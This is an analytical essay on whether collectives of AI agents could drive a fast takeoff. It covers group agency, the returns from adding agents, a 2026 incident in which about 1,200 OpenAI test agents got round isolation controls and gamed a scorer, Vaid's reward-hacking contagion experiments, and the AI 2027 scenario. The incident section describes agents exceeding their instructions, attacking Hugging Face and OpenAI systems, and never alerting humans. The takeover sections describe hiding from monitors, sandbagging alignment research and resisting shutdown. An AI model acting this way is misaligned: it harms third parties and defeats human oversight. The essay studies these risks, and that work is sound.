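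*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues from history that earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units instead of improving individual minds. Language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's career. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the accounts did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

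Improvements in individual minds are part of this history too. Evans and colleagues also cite the finding that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, but the usual explanation is that life in large groups favoured animals with bigger brains. Once human brains had evolved, people could hardly change them, so most further progress had to be social. AI developers, by contrast, can both enlarge the group and improve its members.

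Other evidence comes from single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work on hard problems, their written reasoning resembles a debate between people who question and correct each other, and strengthening this pattern makes the answers more accurate. This supports the view that good reasoning involves several perspectives, but it also shows that one model can supply them all, which weakens the case for needing many agents.

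Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, repeat the claim that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. This adds little independent support, since two of the three also wrote the earlier essay. In a friendly reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent.

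### When a group is an agent

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), which both Google DeepMind papers cite, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms judgements and aims as a group and reliably acts on them. A crowd running from a fire does not qualify, because each person judges and acts separately even though they all move the same way.

List and Pettit use what they call the discursive dilemma to show that a group's judgement cannot always be what most of its members think. Suppose three AI agents look after a company's files. The company's rule is to delete a database if nobody uses it and a backup exists, and otherwise to keep it.

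| | Nobody uses it | A backup exists | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the rule correctly to its own beliefs. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself.

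The group can avoid inconsistency by voting only on the premises and then applying the rule, but then it deletes the database although two of its three members think it should not. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and keep the database, but then it has no consistent reason for its decision and may contradict itself when a related question comes up. List and Pettit proved more generally that when questions are logically connected, no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to all of them if it counts every member equally and decides each question in the same way, from the votes on that question alone.

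This matters for safety because the company could test the three agents separately and find that two of them would have kept the database, yet the system still deletes it. If no backup exists, the system has destroyed the data even though no agent had a bad goal.

How often this dilemma arises depends on how much the agents differ. If three agents each independently accept each of two premises half the time, a majority accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. For very large groups the figure approaches 25 per cent. Instances of one model would disagree less and so face the dilemma less often, but a patchwork of agents is useful because its members differ.

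A market does badly on List and Pettit's test. If the price of code review rises, more agents will offer it, but the market has not judged that more review is needed, even though the increase can look like a decision. The market also has no aim that it would pursue another way if the higher price attracted no one. The agents in it have aims, and some may be very capable, but nobody could predict the market's behavior by asking what the market wants.

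A firm usually counts as one goal-directed agent. Its board can conclude that the company will run out of cash, adopt a plan to prevent this, and sell a warehouse. If the sale falls through, the managers look for a loan. The company keeps this aim when directors leave, and it may act on a judgement that several of them privately reject.

A group of orchestrated AI agents may or may not count as one unified agent. The group that writes the financial report has an aim and adjusts its work to reach it, but only until the report is finished. Agent A also makes all the important judgements, so an observer could predict what the group will do by studying A and treating the others as its tools, which would make the group one agent with helpers.

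The aim would instead belong to the arrangement as a whole if the company kept a list of open problems, a budget and a rule for settling disagreements, and if the work continued towards the same result after someone replaced A. Developers have a good reason to build such arrangements, since they don't want a long project to fail when one instance stops. The separate agents in the Hugging Face incident are a harder case because they organised themselves.

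### What more agents add

A group can be an agent without being very capable, so whether a patchwork of agents could drive a fast takeoff depends on how much each additional agent contributes. Ramez Naam, who also doubts that there will be runaway self-improvement, thinks this contribution shrinks quickly. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he distinguishes speed from intelligence. More agents often finish a job sooner, but they help much less with problems too hard for one agent, and the gains may stop altogether.

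Naam finds that in experiments, even with 100 agents, the gains on harder problems are far below what models forecasting an intelligence explosion assume. Extending the curves to a billion agents widens the gap to orders of magnitude. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, ten times as much AI activity yields roughly 25 per cent more experiments. But a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same figures however well the agents worked together, so they are weaker evidence about agents than they seem.

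The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents fall. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens, so working in parallel, they could finish in half the time. More generally, n agents achieve as much as one agent with n^λ times as many tokens. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it measures how much team members duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Ord estimates that ten agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

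The table extends this estimate to larger groups. The last column uses the purely illustrative assumption that a single agent's test score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

| Agents | How much sooner they finish | Extra points if they work as long as one agent would |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times | 5 to 7 |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times | 10 to 14 |
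| 1,000,000 | 729 to 15,625 times | 14 to 21 |

So Ord and Naam can both be right. A million agents might do in an hour work that would take one agent 1 to 21 months, and still fail at a problem that one agent could not solve in those months. The larger figures are a long extrapolation, and they assume that the work can be divided a million ways.

A team of agents often can't outperform a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from December 2025, compares the two and explains why coordination can hurt a team's performance. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while members of a team must compress what they know into messages. According to the summary in *from agents to systems the real future*, a centrally coordinated team did about 80 per cent better than one agent on financial tasks that could be split into parallel parts. Teams without a coordinator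 did about 9 per cent better at navigating changing websites. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

Agents that worked independently multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked their work. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), a Chinese article on organising agents, sensibly concludes that the number of independent and useful lines of exploration matters more than the number of agents. It also warns that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to the rest through shared memory.

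The same research found that coordination usually stopped helping once a single agent got more than about 45 per cent of a task right. This is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis, because as models improved, teams would lose their advantage on more and more tasks. But they would gain an advantage on new and harder ones, much as Shah expected systems of many parts to move on to harder work. Teams might then always be useful for the hardest tasks, though their members and the tasks would change every few months.

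Combining different models also seems to help. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that in experiments with eight agents, teams combining OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. GPT-4o relied more on its own observations, and GPT-5.4 considered more alternative explanations. Beyond the best team size, each additional agent cost money and made the results worse. Genewein and colleagues note that the agents in today's collectives are often the same general model with different instructions, so their specialisation is superficial and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

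Simply connecting agents achieves very little. The Superminds Test examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with a reported two million members. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence*, the network did not outperform a single leading model on complex reasoning. This is a fair test of whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a large group, but it is weak evidence about agents with assigned roles, a common goal and someone to check their work.

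The best example on the other side is from mathematics. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) mentions that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and solved it. A proof suits a large group because many agents can try different approaches and one success is enough. To know how much the number of agents contributed, though, we would need to see what a few agents could do with the same total budget and more time.

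Davenport concludes that large groups of agents should be illegal. He thinks people can follow what perhaps ten agents are doing, but not thousands. A human supervisor can still check the final proof, or have a computer check it, but checking 10,000 agents while they send emails, spend money or change a company's software is much harder.

### How fast this route could be

A patchwork of agents could improve suddenly. A new orchestrator is only software, so thousands of companies could install it within days, and existing agents would become more useful without anyone training a new model. But this would be a single jump, and a fast takeoff would require the collective to keep improving itself.

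Genewein and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Specialisation makes work cheaper, the savings pay for more agents, and a larger group allows further specialisation. If each round cut costs by 20 per cent, the same budget would pay for 25 per cent more agents. With λ at 0.6 to account for duplicated work, the extra agents would raise output by about 14 per cent a round. Over ten rounds, output would rise nearly fourfold, or more than ninefold without duplication. Each round also needs a new way to specialise, and the group will eventually run out of good ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the process will matter much.

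The more familiar route is for the agents to do AI research, where progress can accelerate despite falling returns. In Eth and Davidson's model, it accelerates if r, the return on research effort, is above 1. Researchers estimate r from the history of human research, so the estimate already accounts for people duplicating each other's work. If agents lose about as much to duplication as people do, r stays the same. If λ, which measures the returns to adding parallel researchers, were half as large for agents as for people, r would also halve. A value of 1.2 would become 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but did not.

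Naam tentatively estimates that the software feedback measured so far is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He thinks closing that gap may take repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would supply them. That doubt is reasonable for today's models, but the economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, was unsure how much it matters while the models keep improving steadily. Ten thousand agents that each choose experiments badly may waste most of their computing power, but a better model improves the judgement of all of them at once.

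Falling returns also limit how far a company can get ahead by running more agents. If Ord's estimate holds, a company with ten times as many agents as its rival gets only three to five times as much done. A better model or a secret method of coordination could still put it far ahead. Its agents would then probably form a centrally run collective, because the company would want them all to work on its own plan. If well organised, that collective could pass List and Pettit's test. If the lead came instead from thousands of firms buying services from each other's agents, progress could be just as fast, but no single set of goals would direct it.

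## The Hugging Face incident: separate agents acting together

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks, with controls meant to stop them from communicating. About 1,200 found a way to communicate anyway, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to work together or given them a common goal.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised. Hjalmar Wijk is a colleague of Cotra's at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had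 taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents did.

### An aim that came from impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The test's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks the named flaw cannot lead to the flag, so no honest attempt can succeed. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable.

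Some agents had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. On the evening of 8 July, one with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, and would fail any agent that had cheated, even if its answer was right. Fooling the scorer became the group's main aim, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn from the attack how the scorer worked.

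OpenAI's scorer did no such check. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of their further work improved their scores. The group was persistent and inventive, but it worked for days under a mistaken belief about its situation.

The impossible tasks largely explain which agents joined. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

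### What looked like one agent

When one agent on the board found a promising way forward in the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent soon took part. By that afternoon, about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned the attack.

Work also passed from one agent to another. About ten hours after an agent posted the first request for help, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent thanked it and began to divide the work among others.

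This successor became an important coordinator among the 1,200 agents. While it was active, it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board. Its share fell from close to 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

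The agents also developed rules that let them put shared work on hold, veto a proposal or name an owner for a project. One team had agreed that only one member would write to a shared store, but then a file disappeared and that member did not answer. Another member looked at what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The designated writer later returned and thanked it. On another occasion, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

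Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Certain experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents with little budget left. One volunteer promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have eventually gone ahead.

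These sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the others gain three passes in total and the volunteer loses 0.02. The agent should volunteer even if it values another agent's pass only 1 per cent as much as its own. The sacrifices are good evidence that the agents gave some weight to each other's success, but even a small weight would explain them.

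### What did not

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If there were 30,000, for example, the 1,200 that did were 4 per cent. This is weak evidence of what the others would have done, because most of them probably never found the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look around, and OpenAI found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the board.

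A few agents found the board and left, reasoning that the others were attacking real systems and that this was wrong. Those that stayed often got in each other's way. One complained that another agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that it had ignored requests to pause. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply, and went ahead. One mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. After that, some agents began signing their messages so others could check who had sent them.

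Individual tasks still mattered to many of the agents. One agent was the first to propose a kind of experiment on the scorer and persuaded others to try it, then removed its own version minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high. A unified agent would not have treated one part of the work so differently from the rest.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply. This suggests that the group depended heavily on its coordinators, though it had also lost many ordinary members and had found nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

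The board outlasted most of the agents that had built it. A later wave of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July without realising what it was, and new agents had built another within two days. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until a security alert on 19 July led the company to stop the test. The collective could partly recover from losing members or records because new instances had similar problems and habits. On List and Pettit's test for group agency, it was a borderline case because it sometimes reached joint judgements and acted on them but had no dependable way of doing so.

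The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
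| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason connected with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned the group's interests. The common aim looks mostly like several hundred agents each having the same individual aim. That aim was specific to this test, and there is no sign that the agents shared a goal they would have carried into other work.

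### Why the agents joined forces

Identical incentives explain much of why the agents acted together. They faced the same kind of task and what they believed was the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would work for all. They were not competing for a limited number of passes, so an agent lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery. But incentives alone do not explain why an agent would end its own run for the others.

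Shared training made cooperation easier. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because they were the same or similar models with similar problems. They also had the same ideas independently. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent apparently reinvented the mailbox, and this time the practice spread.

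OpenAI thinks the behaviour started with training agents to collaborate. It trains its models to hand work to other agents with an official tool, and some learned to look for other agents even when they did not have the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

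Training of this kind may also have taught agents to obey each other. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not allow it. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, says it is important to learn how easily agents will give up their own task for one that a group assigns. Anderson notes that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though the case seems less serious. The tendency is therefore not confined to one company. To find out how much collaboration training contributes, someone would have to train a similar model without that training and run the same test.

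Finally, agents may have copied each other. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company went beyond its instructions, but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". We can't tell from the records how much difference the peers made, since an agent that had reached the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat already. Controlled experiments can separate the influence of peers from an agent's existing inclination to cheat.

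### Vaid's experiments on copying

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions expressly prohibited.

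In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually marked as accepted or rejected. In the network experiment, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours over several rounds, without such labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that stayed honest. These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

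| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The team results are strong evidence of copying, because Vaid could show agents the same cheat and change only its label. The network comparison is a little weaker because Vaid chose where the first cheater sat but not which agents later had cheating neighbours, so some of the gap could come from problems that tempted whole neighbourhoods to cheat. Still, cheating spread from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

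Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents may also copy the cheat because they learn a method from it, since no honest program could pass. Both reasons probably contribute, because many agents copied even cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

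Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent did so. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Something similar happened on a larger scale in July, when agents turned their attention from the task to what they thought the scorer would accept.

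The cheating did not become a lasting goal, at least in the networks. When the agents there moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The influence came mainly from what an agent could see at the time. In the OpenAI test, agents could see the same board for days as they worked.

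Models differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Claude may have been better trained for such situations, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were short programming problems in which cheating harmed nobody outside the experiment.

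### How serious the incident was

In Cotra's personal opinion, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual agents. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes Cotra as finding the incident "far more severe" than expected.

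The takeover Cotra describes would begin inside an AI company. Agents would establish a hidden operation on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of how the company developed later models, at a time when governments and armies might depend on those models. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step, a lasting hidden operation, by about the end of February 2027. The later steps would take longer.

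"More than halfway" is a judgement about how agents behave, and the rest of the way may be harder. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. A takeover would require them to pursue a goal that lasted beyond the test and to hide from people for months. In the transcripts, they tried hard to fool the automated scorer but very rarely reasoned about deceiving humans. Cotra replies that they could easily have done so if they had been worried about human investigators. That is plausible, since the skills overlap, but it doesn't explain where the more ambitious goal would come from.

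Anderson suggests that agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others because they need more help, and that the groups that form may end up with more ambitious goals than most individual agents have. Anderson admits that the July incident gives only mixed support for this. The agents looked for others when they were stuck, but the group's aim stayed modest.

At the other extreme is the view that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks. The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security specialists who see an ordinary failure caused by poor isolation and a badly run test. The security specialists have a good case about the causes. OpenAI had set impossible tasks, let agents work on them for days, and left out safeguards that its products use. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's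 normal software and instructions, which could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

However, the agents were trying hard to get a passing score, which their developers had meant only as a measure of the task. Their instructions told them to use the named flaw and nothing else. They knew that the attack went beyond this, and many said so in their reasoning. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, even though the goal was narrow and temporary, and Hugging Face still lost some private data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that people who describe the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

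A third reading comes from Bariach and Law (2026), who argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that well-aligned agents do not necessarily form a well-aligned collective, so people must also judge the safety of the group and its surroundings. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, agents that respect limits may lose out to agents that do not.

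Vaid's results support Bariach and Law better than the July incident does. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen it cheat 7 per cent of the time, and might have deployed it in teams where it would cheat 94 per cent of the time. A test of one agent could have predicted that only if it also showed the agent other agents' work. In the July incident, most of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they met. Tests of single agents could have revealed that, and OpenAI found in hindsight that complex cheating had been increasing during training.

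Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, goes further and compares the agents to a human tribe. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe also builds up norms, admires sacrifice and maintains institutions that outlive its members. The agents' vetoes, volunteers and signed messages fit this description well. But nearly all the agents were instances of one model trained on human writing, so they may have reproduced ways of organising found in that writing rather than developed their own culture. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that it is still unclear which concepts suit large groups of language models.

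### What this means for Drexler's view of collusion

Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile if engineers make the systems different and keep them apart. The incident met few of these conditions:

| Condition that should hinder collusion | The incident |
|---|---|
| Many systems | About 1,200 took part, but each newcomer could add help and information |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Nearly all were instances of one model with the same kind of task |
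| Single decisions and hidden actions | Agents worked for days and described their actions to each other |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Agents that disagreed usually left, and none alerted a human |

So the incident fits Drexler's account of when systems collude fairly well, except that the number of systems did not protect anyone. It weakens the more comforting claim that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that prevent collusion. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents and start each one fresh, but the agents shared one service that they needed for ordinary work, and this was enough to give them a common memory.

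The most worrying part is that no agent alerted a human. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that none would was about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower or their decisions were closely linked. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A company could fix the second problem cheaply by giving every agent a way to contact a person, but agents would still have to use it.

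Using different models as checks would probably also help. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the research model in the attack, so two models from one company were not different enough. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in Vaid's experiments, but Mythos 5's behaviour in the British tests suggests that choosing a different developer does not guarantee better behaviour. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models, because something that misleads one instance is likely to mislead others of the same kind.

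The timing of an objection also matters. In one experiment by Vaid's team, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, after the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. At first, collusion may therefore be as fragile as Drexler hoped, but it may be much harder to stop once it appears to be working. OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who responded to the outage in early July did not know what the boards were for.

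## The misalignment argument without a single agent

In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents pursued a common aim for days with no single agent in charge. The leading AI in a fast takeoff might be just as loose a group, or it might be a set of components with no common aim at all. The argument for ranking misalignment above every other danger assumes something tighter. Its five steps fare very differently under the three forms the lead could take:

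| Step | One agent | Many instances of one model | Separate components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress outruns correction | Holds | Holds | Holds, but weakens if people approve each stage |
| 2. The lead sits in one system | Holds if rivals fall far behind | Weakens: one model leads, but as a group | Fails, though one company may lead |
| 3. The system keeps its goals over long spans | Holds if the agent has lasting goals | Weakens: the goals must last in the group | Fails unless something plans for the whole |
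| 4. The goals are unintended | Holds as far as it ever did | Holds, and every instance has the same fault | Weakens: many small goals with different faults |
| 5. The goals decide the outcome | Follows | Follows only if the instances combine | Fails |

Step 1 hardly depends on the form, but it also makes the other dangers worse. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats power-seeking as the most likely route to catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people intervene. That reasoning assumes people have time to intervene. Speed alone is no reason to put misalignment first, because in a six-month takeoff an engineered pathogen or an arms race might also run its course before anyone could stop it.

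Step 2 matters less than it seems to. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no single person or country rules the world. People could lose control in the same way, without any one AI beating the others, if nearly all the most capable systems sought power that nobody meant them to have and those systems drove most scientific and economic growth. A defender of the argument can therefore replace "one system leads" with "the leading systems all have the same fault", but then has to explain why the fault would be so widespread.

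### The collective in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed story of a takeoff led by many instances of one model. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published it in April 2025, and Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Drexler's report six years earlier, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows an invented American company called OpenBrain:

1. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, partly because experiments still take computing power.
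2. The company starts to train the copies in teams. In one exercise, an instance and a thousand others get a few hundred chips and some research problems, and their score depends on how impressive the joint result is.
3. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times as fast as people. OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning the whole group.
4. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at tasks, and the trainers can check honesty only in narrow areas. The group ends up aiming to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown.
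5. Agent-4 holds back the alignment research that might expose it. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying signs, but a Chinese rival is two months behind, and in one of the story's two endings a committee votes 6–4 to carry on.
6. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

The individual copies of Agent-4 have no drive to preserve themselves, because OpenBrain routinely shuts copies down during research. The collective does have such a drive, according to the scenario, because survival and influence help the group achieve its other goals, and because groups that neglect them tend to lose out to groups that don't.

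The point about usefulness applies Omohundro's argument to a group, and it works if the group has lasting aims. The point about competition fits firms in a market better than it fits Agent-4, which has no rival collective inside OpenBrain, though its subdivisions might compete for computing power. Training in teams seems a better explanation. If the score depends on the joint result, training will strengthen whatever habits keep a project going after some of its members stop. OpenAI's agents showed such habits in July 2026, but their shared aim didn't extend beyond the test they were taking.

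The collective also becomes much more unified as the story goes on. Large organisations of Agent-2 copies don't work very well, but the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". So even in this scenario, a fast takeoff can start with a loose group, though the takeover comes after the group has become close to a single agent. The scenario doesn't address whether a loose group could complete a takeover.

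### What its authors have revised

The scenario puts one American company far ahead, but its authors now think a close race is more likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explains that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. The gap was closing by the time they published, but changing the scenario to match would have affected the whole story. Lifland thinks they could have foreseen the close race if they had realised that no company would hold most of the computing power.

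The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has since published a version with rivals. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other companies are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

A close race weakens step 2, though perhaps not for long. Lifland expects rivals to check each other, but also to trust each other less and cut more corners. A two-month lead matters a lot when progress is very fast. The leader might buy computing power from companies whose AI uses it less effectively, or become the only supplier a government trusts.

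If several companies stay about equally advanced, the outcome depends on whether their AI systems are misaligned at the same time. Suppose three companies each have a 40 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. If those chances are independent, all three systems are misaligned only about 6 per cent of the time, and a well-behaved system is usually available to help monitor the others. If the companies all use the same training methods, and those methods work either for everyone or for no one, all three systems are misaligned 40 per cent of the time. Lifland is very unsure how strongly alignment in one company's system would correlate with alignment in another's. Lifland thinks three misaligned systems could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were.

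The group's forecasts of speed have also changed. The scenario takes nine months to get from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for a similar stretch was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. It also gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability than the group's earlier model did, because it allows for the time needed to train a new model before an improved method has any effect. A slower takeoff would help people correct mistakes whatever form the AI took.

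Forecasts of when this might start have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for human-level general AI moved from 2028, when *AI 2027* was published, to around 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates affect how urgent the problem is, but they are little evidence of whether one agent would be in charge.

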